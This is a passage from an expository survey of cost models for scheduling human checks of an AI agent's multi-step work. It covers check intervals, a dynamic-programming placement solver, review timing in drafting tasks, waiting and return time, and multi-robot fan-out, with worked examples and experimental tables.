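As before, a check costs as much as *v* agent steps, each of which is one model call. An attempt at a stretch of *k* steps costs *k* + *v* and succeeds with probability *p*^*k*, so the agent needs *p*^(−*k*) attempts per stretch on average. There are *N*/*k* stretches.

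To find the best interval, write *β* for −ln *p*, which is close to the error rate when errors are rare. The logarithm of the cost per step is then ln(1 + *v*/*k*) + *βk*. Setting its derivative to zero gives *k*² + *vk* = *v*/*β*, and the positive solution is

*k*\* = ½ ( √(*v*² + 4*v*/*β*) − *v* )

The curve has a single lowest point, so for a long task the best whole number is *k*\* rounded either up or down. When both the error rate and *v* times the error rate are small, the formula simplifies to √(*v*/(1 − *p*)), the same as the silent-error rule.

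In the 16-step example, a check and an agent step each take 10 seconds, so *v* is 1 and *k*\* is 2.8. Splitting the task into four stretches of three steps and one of four, with a check after each, adds 125 seconds to the first run, compared with 192 for confirming every step and 609 for reviewing only at the end.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, but Zhao and colleagues prove that it still gives useful bounds when they are not. Suppose the chance of an error, given that the attempt has gone well so far, always lies between 3% and 7%, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The expected cost then lies between the formula's values for 3% and 7%. For 16 steps with a check every four and *v* = 1, those values are 22.6 and 26.7 agent steps, which is a fairly narrow range given that the error rate can more than double.

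### The test on GPT-6 Astra

The experiment with GPT-6 Astra from the previous section also tested intermediate intervals. At each of the 16 steps, the model had to multiply a number by a constant, add another constant, and keep the last 16 digits. The researchers estimated the error rate of 0.049 from separate chains and fixed their forecasts before measuring. They then counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 model calls and asked which interval would give the lowest total.

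The forecast intervals were 4, 8 and 16 steps, and the measurements agreed in all three cases. The table gives the number of model calls, including the first run, calculated from the formula at that error rate.

| Price of a check | *k*\* | Check every step, *T*(1) | Best interval tested | Check only the end, *T*(16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 33.6 | 24.5 (every 4) | 38.0 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 84.1 | 35.9 (every 8) | 44.7 |
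| 16 | 11.6 | 286.0 | 71.5 (every 16) | 71.5 |

The match at a price of 16 is the least impressive of the three. Checking every 8 steps would cost 71.7 calls, almost exactly as much as checking only at the end, so the measurement could easily have shown it to be cheaper. The agreement on cost is more convincing. For checks every 4 steps at a price of 1, the forecast was 24.4 calls and the measured average was 24.2, with a 95% interval from 22.3 to 26.3.

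A second experiment tested whether the theory could be used to choose a policy in advance. The candidates included running without checks, taking a majority vote among repeated answers, checking each step, and checking each stretch of steps and rerunning it on failure. The goal was to use the fewest calls while letting at most 10% of chains end wrong, given that each check took a measured 0.874 calls. The theory predicted that checking every four steps would be best. On 100 fresh chains, this policy used the fewest calls of any that met the goal. One chain failed, and the average was 25.2 calls per chain, exactly as forecast.

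No person did the checking. In the test with three prices, the researchers assigned a price to the error-free program that checked the results. In the policy test, a program first combined the known constants of each stretch into a single formula, and the researchers did not count that arithmetic as a cost. The results are good evidence for the formula when checks are reliable and their cost is known. They don't show how long a person would take to review four steps, or whether that person would catch the error.

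The paper also suggests how automatic checks could reduce the number of full reviews. In a calculated example, the agent has an error rate of 5% and a full check takes two model calls. Used alone, the full check works best about every 5 steps, and the process uses 1.81 calls per step. Suppose a quick check is added after each step that takes 0.2 calls, misses 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. The full check can then wait for 51 steps, and the total falls to 1.41 calls per step. If a person did the full check, they would need to review about a tenth as often.

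### Why a check needs a fixed part

All of these rules assume that a check takes the same effort whether it covers one step or sixteen. Part of the effort is fixed, since for each check the user has to stop what they were doing, open the agent's window and recall what they asked for. But they may also have to read each step, and grouping steps together doesn't shorten the reading.

Waiting to check saves no time if the only work in a check is reading the steps. Four checks of one step each take as long as one check of four steps, but a mistake spoils more work when the check comes later. Zhao and colleagues show that, in their model, the best interval is 1 when the cost of a check is purely proportional to the number of steps it covers. If a check has a fixed cost *v* plus *η* per step, the formula for *k*\* still holds with *v*/(1 + *η*) in place of *v*, so the best interval is shorter.

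The first-error model can include reading time as well. Let *f* be the fixed part of a check and *e* the reading time per step, and suppose that after a correction the user rereads only the steps that the agent has rerun. Every step needs one reading under any policy. Beyond that, reading time acts just like step time, because each rerun step costs the agent *w* and the user *e*. The rule of thumb becomes

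*k* ≈ √( 2*f* / ((1 − *p*)(*w* + *d* + *e*)) )

The next table applies this model to the 16-step example. Checking a single step always takes 10 seconds, but the split between fixed time and reading time varies. Totals are in seconds.

| Fixed part | Reading per step | Check every step | Every 4 steps | Only the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 196 | 106 | 187 |
| 8 | 2 | 196 | 135 | 241 |
| 5 | 5 | 196 | 178 | 321 |
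| 2 | 8 | 196 | 221 | 402 |
| 0 | 10 | 196 | 250 | 456 |

Checking every four steps holds up better than reviewing only at the end, and it still takes less time than either that or confirming every step when half of the 10 seconds goes to reading. Some grouping saves time as long as the fixed part of the 10 seconds is more than about 2 seconds. Below that, the user may as well confirm every step.

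People's review times seem to include both a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of steps reviewed. When Zhou and colleagues added intermediate checks in their later experiment, the average time per check fell by 38%, which they attribute to users having only the most recent steps to consider. A purely fixed cost would not have fallen at all, while a purely proportional one should have fallen by about half or more, since even one extra check halfway through a task halves the number of steps to review each time. This is only a rough inference, because the experiment did not vary the number of steps per check on its own.

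The split also depends on what the agent is making. Zhao and colleagues can treat every check as the same amount of work, however many steps it covers, because in their model the state at the end of a stretch is right exactly when every step in it was right. An edited photograph may come close to this, since a user who sees that the unwanted objects are gone and the background is right has little reason to go through the individual edits. But a shopping cart with four new items takes four comparisons with the list, whether the user checks after each item or at the end.

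## Where should checks go when steps or reviews differ?

Equally spaced checks suit a task whose steps are all equally reliable and equally quick to check, but in many tasks the steps differ. An agent booking a trip may open a dozen pages without trouble and then make a mistake with the date picker, and someone reviewing a long report has more to read at the end than at the start. Zhou and colleagues' solver can handle such tasks because it accepts a separate accuracy, confirmation time, diagnosis time and step time for each step.

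### Planning backward from the end

The model has two possible states after each step, one where the work so far is correct and one where it is incorrect. The start and the finished task are separate states, both correct by definition. In each state, the system either executes the next step or asks the user to verify the work. There is nothing to verify at the start and nothing left to execute after the last step, so every schedule ends with a check. Step *m* keeps correct work correct with probability *p*ₘ, and incorrect work stays incorrect until the user steps in.

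The system cannot observe its own state, only which step the user last verified. The chance that every step since then is right is the product of those steps' accuracies. Once the user has approved the work up to step *i*, the earlier history no longer matters, so a plan only has to specify the next check for each possible *i*. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, but only 136 pairs of a last verified step and a next check.

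For each pair, *T*[*i*, *j*] is the expected remaining time if the user has verified the work up to step *i* and will next check it after step *j*. *V*[*i*] is the smallest of these times over all choices of *j*. As before, the first run of each step and the wording of corrections are left out:

*T*[*i*, *j*] = *c*ⱼ + *P* · *V*[*j*] + Σ *Q*ₘ · (*D*ₘ + *W*ₘ + *V*[*m* − 1])

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The terms are:

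- *c*ⱼ is the time for the check itself.
- *P* is the chance that all steps from *i* + 1 to *j* are right, in which case the user carries on from step *j*.
- *Q*ₘ is the chance that step *m* is the first wrong one, which is the product of the accuracies before it and 1 − *p*ₘ.
- *D*ₘ is the time to inspect steps *i* + 1 to *m*, and *W*ₘ is the time to rerun steps *m* to *j*.
- *V*[*m* − 1] is the remaining time from the last step now known to be right.

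The solver starts at the end, where *V*[*N*] is zero, and works backward. Each *V*[*i*] depends on the values for later steps and on itself, because the user returns to step *i* if the first step after a check is wrong. Collecting the *V*[*i*] terms on one side of the equation and dividing by the accuracy of that first step gives *V*[*i*].

The result is a list that gives the best next check from every starting point. After a correction at step *m*, the system looks up the entry for step *m* − 1. The list has to be recomputed only if the agent replans.

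Computer scientists have solved a closely related problem for machines that crash. In *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem*, Toueg and Babaoğlu considered a sequence of tasks with different running, saving and recovery times. They derived an algorithm for choosing where to save, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of tasks. In their model, the computation restarts from the latest save when a failure is detected, so the model includes nothing like the user's search for the first error.

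In the equation, the time for a check depends on where the check falls but not on how many steps it covers. This limitation is easy to remove by replacing *c*ⱼ with a fixed part plus a reading time for each step from *i* + 1 to *j*. The rest of the calculation stays the same, so the solver could also handle the reading times from the previous section.

### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with five steps whose accuracies are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Checking, inspecting a step and rerunning a step each take one unit of time.

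From step four, the only option is to check after step five. The check costs 1. With probability 0.15 the step is wrong, which costs one inspection and one rerun and puts the user back at step four:

*V*[4] = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + *V*[4]), so *V*[4] = 1.3/0.85 = 1.53

From step three, the user can check after step four or wait until step five. Suppose they wait. Both steps are right with probability 0.72, and then nothing remains. With probability 0.15, step four is wrong, which costs one inspection and two reruns and returns the user to step three. With probability 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275, step four is right and step five is wrong, which costs two inspections and one rerun and returns the user to step four:

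*T*[3, 5] = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + *V*[3]) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53)

If waiting is better, *V*[3] equals *T*[3, 5], so the equation gives 2.03/0.85, or 2.39. Checking after step four would cost 2.96, so waiting is indeed better. Continuing backward fills in the rest of the table.

| Last verified step | Check after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
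| 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| 2 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| 3 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| 4 | | | | | **1.53** |

The user should therefore check after step two and, if that check finds no problem, then only at the end. This takes 7.51 units on average, compared with 8.96 for confirming every step and 9.68 for reviewing only the finished task.

The paper's policy is slightly different. Zhou and colleagues report that the best next check is after step two for a user at step one, and after step three for a user at step two. In the first case the two options are practically tied, at 5.50 and 5.48. In the second, their choice comes to 3.67 in the table, against 3.22 for waiting until the end, and rounding can't explain that gap. Perhaps they drew the diagram from other inputs. Their sensitivity test also has more checks at low accuracy than the formulas for equal steps support.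 Under those formulas, checking every second step is better even at an accuracy of 0.60, taking 24.3 seconds per step against 25.3 for checking every step. The published schedules may therefore include somewhat more checks than the equation calls for.

### How much placement matters

In another simulation, Zhou and colleagues varied the accuracy of steps in the image-editing task, setting it to 0.9 for the first five steps, 0.75 for the next four and 0.95 for the last seven. The solver placed its checks closer together where accuracy was lowest. The square-root rule suggests the same pattern, giving intervals of about 3.9, 2.5 and 5.5 steps when applied to each part separately.

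Moving the checks saves a modest amount of time. With four evenly spaced checks, after steps 4, 8, 12 and 16, the equation gives an average of 134 seconds beyond the first run. Moving the middle two to after steps 7 and 9 reduces the average to 126 seconds.

The five-step example shows a similar effect. The average accuracy there is 0.8, and a user who knew only that would see no difference between checking after steps two and five and checking after steps three and five. With the real accuracies, the first schedule takes 7.52 units and the second 8.05, because the second lets both unreliable steps go by and then adds another step for the agent to redo. (The first figure is slightly above 7.51 because it leaves the planned checks in place after a correction.)

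In the previous section's comparison with random checks, the solver did only slightly better than the best random rate. All the steps within a task were alike, so the comparison could measure the benefit of even spacing but not the benefit of knowing which steps are weak. For the 16-step example with equal steps, the formulas give about 128 seconds beyond the first run for the best random rate, compared with 106 for a check every four steps. Including the 160 seconds of the first run, the difference is 8%, which is consistent with the solver's slight advantage.

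Where to place checks also depends on how long checking, diagnosis and reruns take. Zhou and colleagues let the time for a check rise steadily from 5 seconds after the first step to 12.5 after the sixteenth, and the solver spread the later checks farther apart. Faster diagnosis or faster reruns also widened the spacing, because less time is then lost when an error is found late. The researchers suggest that an interface could speed up diagnosis by grouping low-level actions into larger chunks. Users could then rule out a whole chunk at a time, and the search would grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

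To use any of this, someone has to know which steps are weak. For automated workflows, *Sherlock* (2025) describes planting faults at different points, seeing which ones do the most harm, and placing automatic verifiers at those points. A user with a one-off task can't do that, but they may still know that the agent tends to fail on date pickers, for example. In the examples above, a rough idea of where the weak steps are would give most of the gain.

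Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, analyze a simplified pipeline in which a tool may get worse without anyone noticing. They show that if a check affects neither later errors nor later observations, each decision can be made on its own, without planning ahead. When a user supervises an agent, a check does affect what comes later, so the solver has to work backward.

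### An agent that drifts from what the user wants

The time model treats a result as either right or wrong. A piece of writing or a web page is more often somewhat off, partly because the user never fully explained what they wanted. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) starts from this situation.

In their model, an agent produces a draft in *N* steps, one component per step. For each component *t*, the user has a target *Z*ₜ that the agent cannot see. At *K* chosen steps, the user reads the whole draft so far and comments on it, and the agent revises the draft and goes on. The number of reviews is fixed in advance, and the question is where to put them. If the reviews come after steps *s*₁ to *s*_K, the total loss is

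*J* = E[Σ (*x*ₜ − *Z*ₜ)²] + Σ *C*(*s*ₖ)

where *x*ₜ is the final version of component *t*, treated as a number, and *C*(*s*) is the cost of reviewing the draft after step *s*. The first sum measures how far the finished work is from what the user wanted, and the second measures the user's effort.

The problem can be solved under three assumptions. First, the expected squared error of a new component, *ρ*(*r*), depends only on the number of steps *r* since the last review, and grows with *r*. If the target wanders at random with variance *σ*² per step, for instance, then *ρ*(*r*) is *σ*²*r*. Second, the next review reduces this error to a fixed fraction *κ*, and later reviews don't reduce it further. Third, components written after the last review keep their full error. The schedule's effect then depends only on the gaps between reviews, the number of steps after the last review and the review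 costs.

If reviews cost nothing, the best gaps between them differ by at most one step, because error grows faster than the length of a gap. For example, with a wandering target, gaps of two and four steps accumulate 3 + 10 = 13 units of error before revision, while two gaps of three steps accumulate 12.

Luo and Ding's main theorem is that, when a longer draft costs more to review, each gap between reviews in the best schedule is at least as long as the one before it. To see why, suppose a gap of four steps comes right before a gap of two. Swapping them leaves the error unchanged, because each gap contributes the same error wherever it falls. The only review that moves is the one between the two gaps, which now comes two steps earlier, when there is less to read. The swap therefore lowers the total cost, so a schedule with a shrinking gap cannot be the best one.

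For the simplest case, in which the target wanders at random and each review adds *λ* to the loss for every step drafted so far, the paper gives an exact procedure. It starts with reviews after each of the first *K* steps. It then adds the remaining steps one at a time, each wherever it raises the loss least, either in a gap before a review or in the unreviewed stretch at the end. Lengthening an early gap raises the loss more because every later review then covers a longer draft. With ten steps, three reviews, *κ* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.4*σ*², the procedure puts the reviews after steps 1, 4 and 9. The loss is 11.0 in units of *σ*², compared with 12.0 for the more even schedule of 2, 5 and 8, and 55 for no review at all, so here too the exact positions matter much less than having the reviews.

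A second theorem deals with steep review costs. If each additional step of draft raises the cost of a review by more than *ρ*(*N* − *K*) − *κρ*(2), all *K* reviews should come immediately, after the first *K* steps, and the rest of the work should go unreviewed. This result assumes that the number of reviews is fixed. Take ten steps and three reviews again, with *κ* = 0.2 and *λ* = 7*σ*², just above the threshold. Reviewing after steps 1, 2 and 3 gives a loss of 70.6, compared with 55 for no reviews and 50.2 for a single review after step 3. In this ten-step case, whenever the theorem's condition holds, three reviews are worse than none, no matter how much of the error a review removes. A user who could choose the number of reviews would do fewer of them rather than put them all at the beginning.

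### Two experiments with simulated reviewers

Luo and Ding tested five review schedules, plus one with no reviews, on two kinds of work. Each task had ten steps, and each of the five schedules included three reviews.

In the first experiment, an agent wrote related-work sections for 40 papers accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, one paragraph per step, from only each paper's title and abstract. In the second, the agent built ten web pages, section by section, each from a short prompt. Language models filled all the other roles, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as both reviewer and judge for the papers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both for the web pages. The reviewer had the real related-work section for each paper and a document describing the intended design for each web page. The judge scored the final results from 1 to 10, on coverage and factual accuracy for the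 papers and on fit with the intended design and clarity of layout for the web pages.

The next table gives the average scores with their standard errors. For the papers, reading cost is the number of draft tokens the reviewer read. For the web pages, it is the sum of the step numbers at which reviews took place.

| Reviews after steps | Papers: reading cost | Papers: score | Web pages: reading cost | Web pages: score |
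|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 6 | 6.21 ± 0.30 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 10 | 7.74 ± 0.21 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 14 | 7.04 ± 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 15 | 7.56 ± 0.20 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 24 | 6.58 ± 0.26 |

Review clearly helped in both experiments. For the papers, its timing made no visible difference to quality. The five schedules with reviews scored within 0.2 points of each other, and their standard errors are nearly as large. The schedules differ in how much reading they require. Early reviews require less, almost by construction, because early drafts are short.

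Timing mattered more for the web pages. Bunching the reviews at either end gave worse pages than spreading them out. But the ranking of the three spread-out schedules doesn't fit the theory very well. A schedule with widening gaps (1, 3, 6) scored best, but its lead over the nearly even one (2, 5, 8) is within the standard errors. The other schedule with widening gaps (1, 4, 9) scored half a point below the nearly even one and saved the reviewer hardly any reading.

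Luo and Ding combine quality and cost by subtracting a penalty for reading from the score. Whatever the size of the penalty, the schedules that come out best have gaps that never shrink. These are 1, 4, 9 or 1, 2, 3 for the papers, and 1, 3, 6 or 1, 2, 3 for the web pages. This agrees with the main theorem, but it is a weak test because four of the five schedules with reviews follow the rule, including 2, 5, 8, whose gaps are two, three and three. The only exception, 7, 8, 9, is an extreme case with no review until step 7. A schedule whose gaps shrink gradually, such as 4, 7, 9, would have been a more informative comparison.

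The researchers also show that their procedure can produce the two best-scoring schedules if *κ* and *λ* have suitable values. They did not measure these values, and the required ones seem to be the reverse of what the scores suggest. A review must remove at least 69% of the squared error for 1, 4, 9 to be the best schedule for the papers, but at most a third for 1, 3, 6 to be the best for the web pages. Yet reviews raised the papers' scores by about one point and the web pages' scores by as much as three. A judge's score is not a squared error, so this mismatch does not refute the procedure, but it gives little reason to trust the procedure's exact output.

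It also matters that no people took part in these experiments. The reviewer was a language model, which can compare a draft with a reference text without getting tired or losing track, and it worked from much the same reference that the judge scored against. People often don't know exactly what they want until they see a draft, so a very early review might be more or less useful with them than it was here.

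### Why both models can favor early checks

Zhou and colleagues minimize the time until the result is correct. In their model, every error gets repaired, the solver chooses how many checks to make, and the last check always comes at the end. Luo and Ding instead minimize a combination of remaining error and reviewing effort. In their model, the number of reviews is fixed in advance, the last steps may go unreviewed, and the result is never exactly right.

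Rising review costs still favor early checks in both models. The swapping argument also works in the time model if the steps are alike and the time for a check grows by a fixed amount with each step of the task. Moving a shorter gap ahead of a longer one then saves exactly that amount times the difference between the gaps. The formula already accounts for the longer gap's additional repeat checks, which now come later. This explains why the solver placed checks further apart toward the end when later checks took longer.

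Early checks also make sense in the time model because early steps may be less reliable. In the five-step example, the first check comes after two steps and the next after three more, because the two weakest steps come first. If the weak steps came last, the checks would be closer together near the end. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a system could start with a cautious estimate of the agent's accuracy and raise it as the user catches and corrects mistakes, so that checks become less frequent over time.

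The damage from an early mistake is a weaker reason to put more checks near the start. If the user reviews only at the end, an early error spoils almost all the work after it, and in the team's later test with people, intermediate checks saved the most time when the error came early. But with checks at regular intervals, an error at the start spoils no more work than one near the end, because the next check is at most one interval away.

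Whether later reviews take more work depends on what the user rereads. Luo and Ding assume that the user rereads the entire draft every time, which makes sense for an essay whose argument has to hold together. But a user who has approved the first four items in a shopping cart can look at only the new ones. The work in each review then depends on how many steps came since the last one, not on where the review falls in the task. Over the whole schedule, the user reads everything up to the last review once, however the reviews are spaced. Swapping two gaps therefore no longer saves any work, and even spacing is best again.

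## How does waiting time change the best choice?

Supervising an agent involves three kinds of delay. Running time is how long the agent works, during which the user may be waiting for it. Response time is how long the agent, having stopped for a check, waits for a user who may have gone elsewhere. Return time is how long a user who comes back from other work needs to recall what they asked for and what the agent has done. The model of Zhou and colleagues has a separate term only for running time, and it counts every second of a rerun as a second of the user's time.

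### When the user waits for the agent

When an agent is slow, discovering an error late costs the user more time because reruns take longer. The next table uses the 16-step image-editing example and the formulas for going back to the first error, changing only the step time. As before, totals are in seconds and leave out the first run.

| Step time | Check every step | Every 2 steps | Every 4 | Every 8 | Only the end |
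|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 181 | 103 | 67 | 53 | 53 |
| 2.5 | 185 | 109 | 77 | 71 | 86 |
| 10 | 196 | 126 | 106 | 124 | 187 |
| 40 | 244 | 198 | 225 | 338 | 591 |

When each step takes 40 seconds, checking every two steps is best, and reviewing only at the end takes more than twice as long as confirming every step. When steps are very fast, the best interval between checks is eight steps or more.

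A user who can do something else during a rerun loses less than the full running time. If *a* is the fraction of each second of agent time that the user loses, *aw* replaces *w* in all the formulas. The row for 2.5 seconds therefore also describes a 10-second step when the user can spend three quarters of the wait on other work.

If the agent has to rerun the whole stretch after a failed check, the exact interval formula of Zhao and colleagues still applies, with *v*, the cost of a check measured in agent steps, equal to *c*/(*aw*). Giving agent time less weight raises *v* and moves the best interval between two limits. When *v* is small and errors are rare, the best interval is about √(*v*/(1 − *p*)) steps, as before. When agent time has almost no weight, only the number of checks matters. Checking every *k* steps takes an average of *p*^(−*k*)/*k* checks per step of the task, which is lowest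 when *k* is −1/ln *p*, roughly the average number of steps the agent completes before making an error.

| Price of a check, *v* | *p* = 0.95, exact | *p* = 0.95, square root | *p* = 0.99, exact | *p* = 0.99, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 14.1 | 26.9 | 31.6 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 44.7 | 61.6 | 100.0 |
| Agent time free | 19.5 | | 99.5 | |

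If a check takes as long as a step, the last four rows correspond to *a* = 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0. As *a* falls, the square-root shortcut keeps growing while the exact interval levels off, so the shortcut becomes misleading once agent time counts for little. When agent time counts for nothing, a stretch of the best length succeeds only 37% of the time, and the user rejects it 1.7 times on average before accepting it.

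Ignoring agent time has less effect on the best interval between checks when the agent goes back only to the first error, because the user still has to search for that error. If a check takes 10 seconds, each inspection 3 seconds and each step 10 seconds, ignoring agent time raises the best interval in a long task from 6 steps to 14 at an accuracy of 0.95, and from 12 to 28 at 0.99.

The value of *a* is hard to determine in practice. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who regularly use agents with waits of 15 seconds to several minutes. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, which mostly felt like wasted time, although one of them stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. One participant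 said that a run might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Such unpredictable waits are hard to plan around, so *a* may stay close to 1 even for a user who is free to leave.

Scheduled checkpoints might lower *a*. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, six of the eight participants said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take over from the agent at any moment. They had to keep watching to catch errors as they happened. A user who knows that the agent will stop after the fourth step can look away until then.

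The user could also do something useful on the same task while waiting. Pu and colleagues built a side chat called Sidecar, which has access to the running agent's record and points out decisions the agent has made without asking. Sixteen people prototyped a web application and generated a video, with and without Sidecar. With it, they spent less time away from the task, felt they made more progress during waits, and noticed choices that their instructions had left open. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to the main conversation.

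### When the agent waits for the user

In the shopping cart example, with 20 seconds per item and a 10-second check, confirming every item takes less time than reviewing only at the end. Suppose the user is working in another window and takes a minute to respond to each request. The time until the cart is ready then includes an extra minute for every check, which raises *c* from 10 to 70 seconds.

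| | User responds at once | User responds after a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step confirmation | 118 | 666 |
| End-of-task review | 136 | 265 |

A much shorter delay of 2.6 seconds would also reverse the order, because the break-even time for a check in this example is 12.6 seconds. The table assumes that the user leaves again after every correction. If they stay until the repaired work passes, the totals fall to 598 seconds for confirming each step and 196 seconds for end-of-task review, which is still much faster.

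These totals show how long the cart takes, and the user's own effort is much smaller. If the user can spend all the time while the agent runs or waits on other things, per-step confirmation takes 95 seconds of their time and end-of-task review takes 33. An absent user therefore has reason to check less often, because each stop leaves the agent idle for longer and the reruns that more frequent checks would prevent take little of the user's time.

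### Letting the agent continue during a check

The agent could also keep working while it waits for an answer. The system described in *Sherlock*, from November 2025, does this with automated verifiers. When a step finishes, a verifier checks its output in the background while the next steps start from the unverified version. The system keeps the later work if the output passes. If the verifier changes the output, the system discards the work that depended on it and continues from the corrected version.

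The system runs ahead only as far as it can get before the verifier finishes, and users can set a tighter limit on the extra computing. The expected waste is

(1 − *m*) × (cost of running and verifying the steps done in the meantime)

where *m* is the probability that the verified output matches the original. For most of the verifiers tested, *m* was above 0.6 to 0.8 on instruction, coding and math tasks, but for some it fell to between 0.10 and 0.13 on tasks that use tools. Running ahead makes little sense there, unless most of the changes are only in wording. For instruction and tool-use tasks, the system therefore keeps the later work when the old and new outputs are similar enough. For code and math, text similarity was no better than chance at telling whether two answers were equivalent, so any revision there triggers a full rollback.

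The researchers found that this cut the average time to a verified result by 21.9% on a set of instruction tasks, 30.6% on math problems and 48.7% on coding tasks, compared with running the same workflows without going ahead. The slowest runs sometimes benefited less. At the 99th percentile for math problems, the reduction was only 5.5%.

The same idea could let an agent keep working while it waits for a person to respond. In the cart example, 70 seconds pass between the request and the user's verdict, and the agent could add three more items in that time. Seven times in eight, the item under review is right and the agent is already three items ahead. Otherwise it discards a minute of work, which wastes computing but hardly delays the cart, because the agent would have been idle anyway. This assumes that the agent can undo the three later steps.

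Sherlock can run several verifications at once, but a person has to do them one after another. A user at the screen who needs 10 seconds per check can keep up with an agent that needs 20 seconds per step, and the review ends 10 seconds after the last step if nothing is wrong. If checks take longer than steps, the user falls further behind with each one. The agent may have finished the task by the time the user finds an early mistake, in which case checking during the run has little advantage over end-of-task review.

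### Coming back after doing something else

Return time lengthens each check, as response time does, but the user is working during it. It also affects whether leaving is worthwhile. In the 16-step example, suppose a user needs 30 seconds to get back into the task after each return. They can either stay at the screen and check every four steps, or leave and come back when the agent finishes a run. The totals below are in seconds and include the first run of 160 seconds.

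| | User's own time | Time until the result is right |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, check every 4 steps | 266 | 266 |
| Leave, review only the end | 130 | 425 |

Leaving halves the time the user spends but delays the result by more than two and a half minutes, even if they always return the moment the agent finishes. Leaving saves the user time as long as getting back into the task takes less than about 83 seconds.

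That calculation counts a minute away as a full minute of useful work. If half the time away is wasted, the user loses 277 seconds by leaving, slightly more than by staying. The people Pu and colleagues interviewed described this kind of loss. They spent longer on other activities than they had planned, and those who opened a new chat to plan their next steps found that it lacked the context of the running task. One participant often missed the end of a run despite watching for it. The interviews didn't measure these losses in seconds, and the closest measurements come from people who operated several robots or drones at once.

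### One person and several machines

Thomas Sheridan's *How often supervisor should sample* (1970) uses the value of information to determine how long a supervisor should wait between looks at a process. Before looking, the supervisor considers each possible observation, works out the best control setting for it, and averages the benefits, weighted by probability. Looking too often costs more than the information is worth, while waiting too long leaves the controls set for conditions that have changed.

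People don't necessarily check as often as a cost model recommends. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) asked people to predict a randomly varying signal and charged them for each sample. The participants tended to avoid long intervals between samples, even when long intervals were best. If users of AI agents do the same, they will check more often than the cost models recommend.

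With several machines, the user can spend one machine's running time on another. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once the fan-out:

fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

Interaction effort is roughly the time the person spends on a robot at each turn, and neglect time is how long the robot then works acceptably without attention. A robot that needs 20 seconds of instruction and then runs for 60 seconds takes up a quarter of the person's time, so the fan-out, the number of such robots one person can run at once, is four.

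For the 16-step task, we can approximate interaction effort by the user's checking and searching, and neglect time by the agent's running time, including reruns. The last column adds a return time of 30 seconds to each check.

| Policy | User's time per task | Agent's time per task | Fan-out | Fan-out with return time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every step | 181 | 176 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Every 4 steps | 67 | 200 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
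| Every 8 steps | 53 | 231 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Only the end | 53 | 295 | 6.6 | 3.3 |

Fan-out can rise without increasing output. Without return time, moving from a check every eight steps to a single check at the end raises the fan-out from 5.3 to 6.6, but the user still completes only about 68 tasks an hour because the additional agents mostly redo spoiled work. Olsen and Goodrich similarly note that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time without helping it reach its goal any sooner.

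Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze. They defined fan-out as activity time divided by interaction time, where activity time runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another. Eight people competed for prizes, each with 18 robots available. Fan-out, measured as the average number of active robots, was 1.46 when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 when they could bounce off, and 5.11 when they could plan a path. Activity time rose almost in proportion to fan-out, from 4.4 to 7.8 to 14.4. Dividing activity time by fan-out gives an interaction effort of about 3 each time, as the formula predicts for robots with the same controls.

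Another test roughly indicates how much effort switching takes. As the researchers made the bouncing robots faster, the number of robots people kept active fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the effort per interaction fell from 3.5 to 2.5. Olsen and Wood attribute the drop in effort to less monitoring and less switching between robots. If they are right, these activities made up more than a quarter of the effort when people had about four robots active. The estimate is uncertain, though, because the simplest robots didn't show the same decline.

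Studies of drone operators suggest larger losses. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to the fan-out model. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, list three kinds of waiting time: the time an operator needs to understand and solve a problem, the time a drone waits while the operator deals with others, and the time the operator takes to respond to a new situation. In simulations, including these waits reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost track of the situation. For highly automated drones that needed attention only in exceptional cases, this loss of awareness still reduced the prediction by 36%. The fall from 4.0 agents to 1.9 in the table above is similar.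 But the drone figures combine slow responses with the effort of catching up, so they don't measure return time alone.

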